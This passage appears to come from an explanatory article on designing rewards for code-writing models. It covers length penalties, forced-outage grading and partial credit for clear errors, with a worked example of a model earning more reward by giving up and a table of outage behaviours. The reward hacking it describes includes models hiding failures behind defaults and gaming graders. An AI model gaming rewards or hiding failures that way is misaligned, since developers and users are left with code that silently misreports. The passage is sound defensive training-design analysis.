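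Kadam cites research that traces longer answers to the way developers train models, but notes that the research didn't study code quality directly. A length penalty on code could lead a model to squeeze several statements into one line, which the developer can prevent by counting syntax elements instead of lines. The model could also drop a time limit that no test exercises. The penalty doesn't discourage `or "USD"`, because this default is shorter than any code that reports a missing currency.

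**Making things fail during grading.** A grader can run each program twice, once normally and once with a service or file broken, as in the failure test above. For the rate lookup, the rewards would change like this:

| What the program does in an outage | Reward if nothing ever fails | Reward with a forced outage |
|---|---|---|
| Raises a connection error | 1 | 1 |
| Returns 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns yesterday's rate with its date, where the task allows this | 1 | 1 |

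Without the outage, training doesn't favor the program that reports the failure over one that hides it. The grader has to vary what it breaks, or the model may learn to report only the kinds of failure it saw in training. Training also needs tasks in which the program should continue despite a failure. A model trained only on rate lookups might write a product page that fails entirely when its panel of related items is missing.

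**Rewarding clear errors.** A developer might give partial reward to a program that can't finish its job but reports this clearly. Karpathy's joke petition for better rewards in cases of exceptions asked for something similar. However, errors are easy to produce. Suppose a correct result gets a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and a clear error 0.3. A model with a probability *p* of solving the task has an expected reward of *p* if it tries and 0.3 if it writes a program that only raises an error, so giving up yields more reward whenever *p* is below 0.3.

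Penalising wrong results makes giving up even more attractive. If a wrong result loses 1 point, trying earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and giving up scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.65. A grader that breaks things on purpose can avoid this problem by giving points for raising an error in the runs it sabotaged and no points for raising one when everything is working.

The grader also needs a test for whether an error message is clear. It can check automatically that the exception has the right type and that the message names the currency or service involved. An LLM judge could assess the wording more flexibly, but length bias might lead it to score long messages higher. To find out whether the training worked, a developer could force the same failures in kinds of program that weren't in the model's training.
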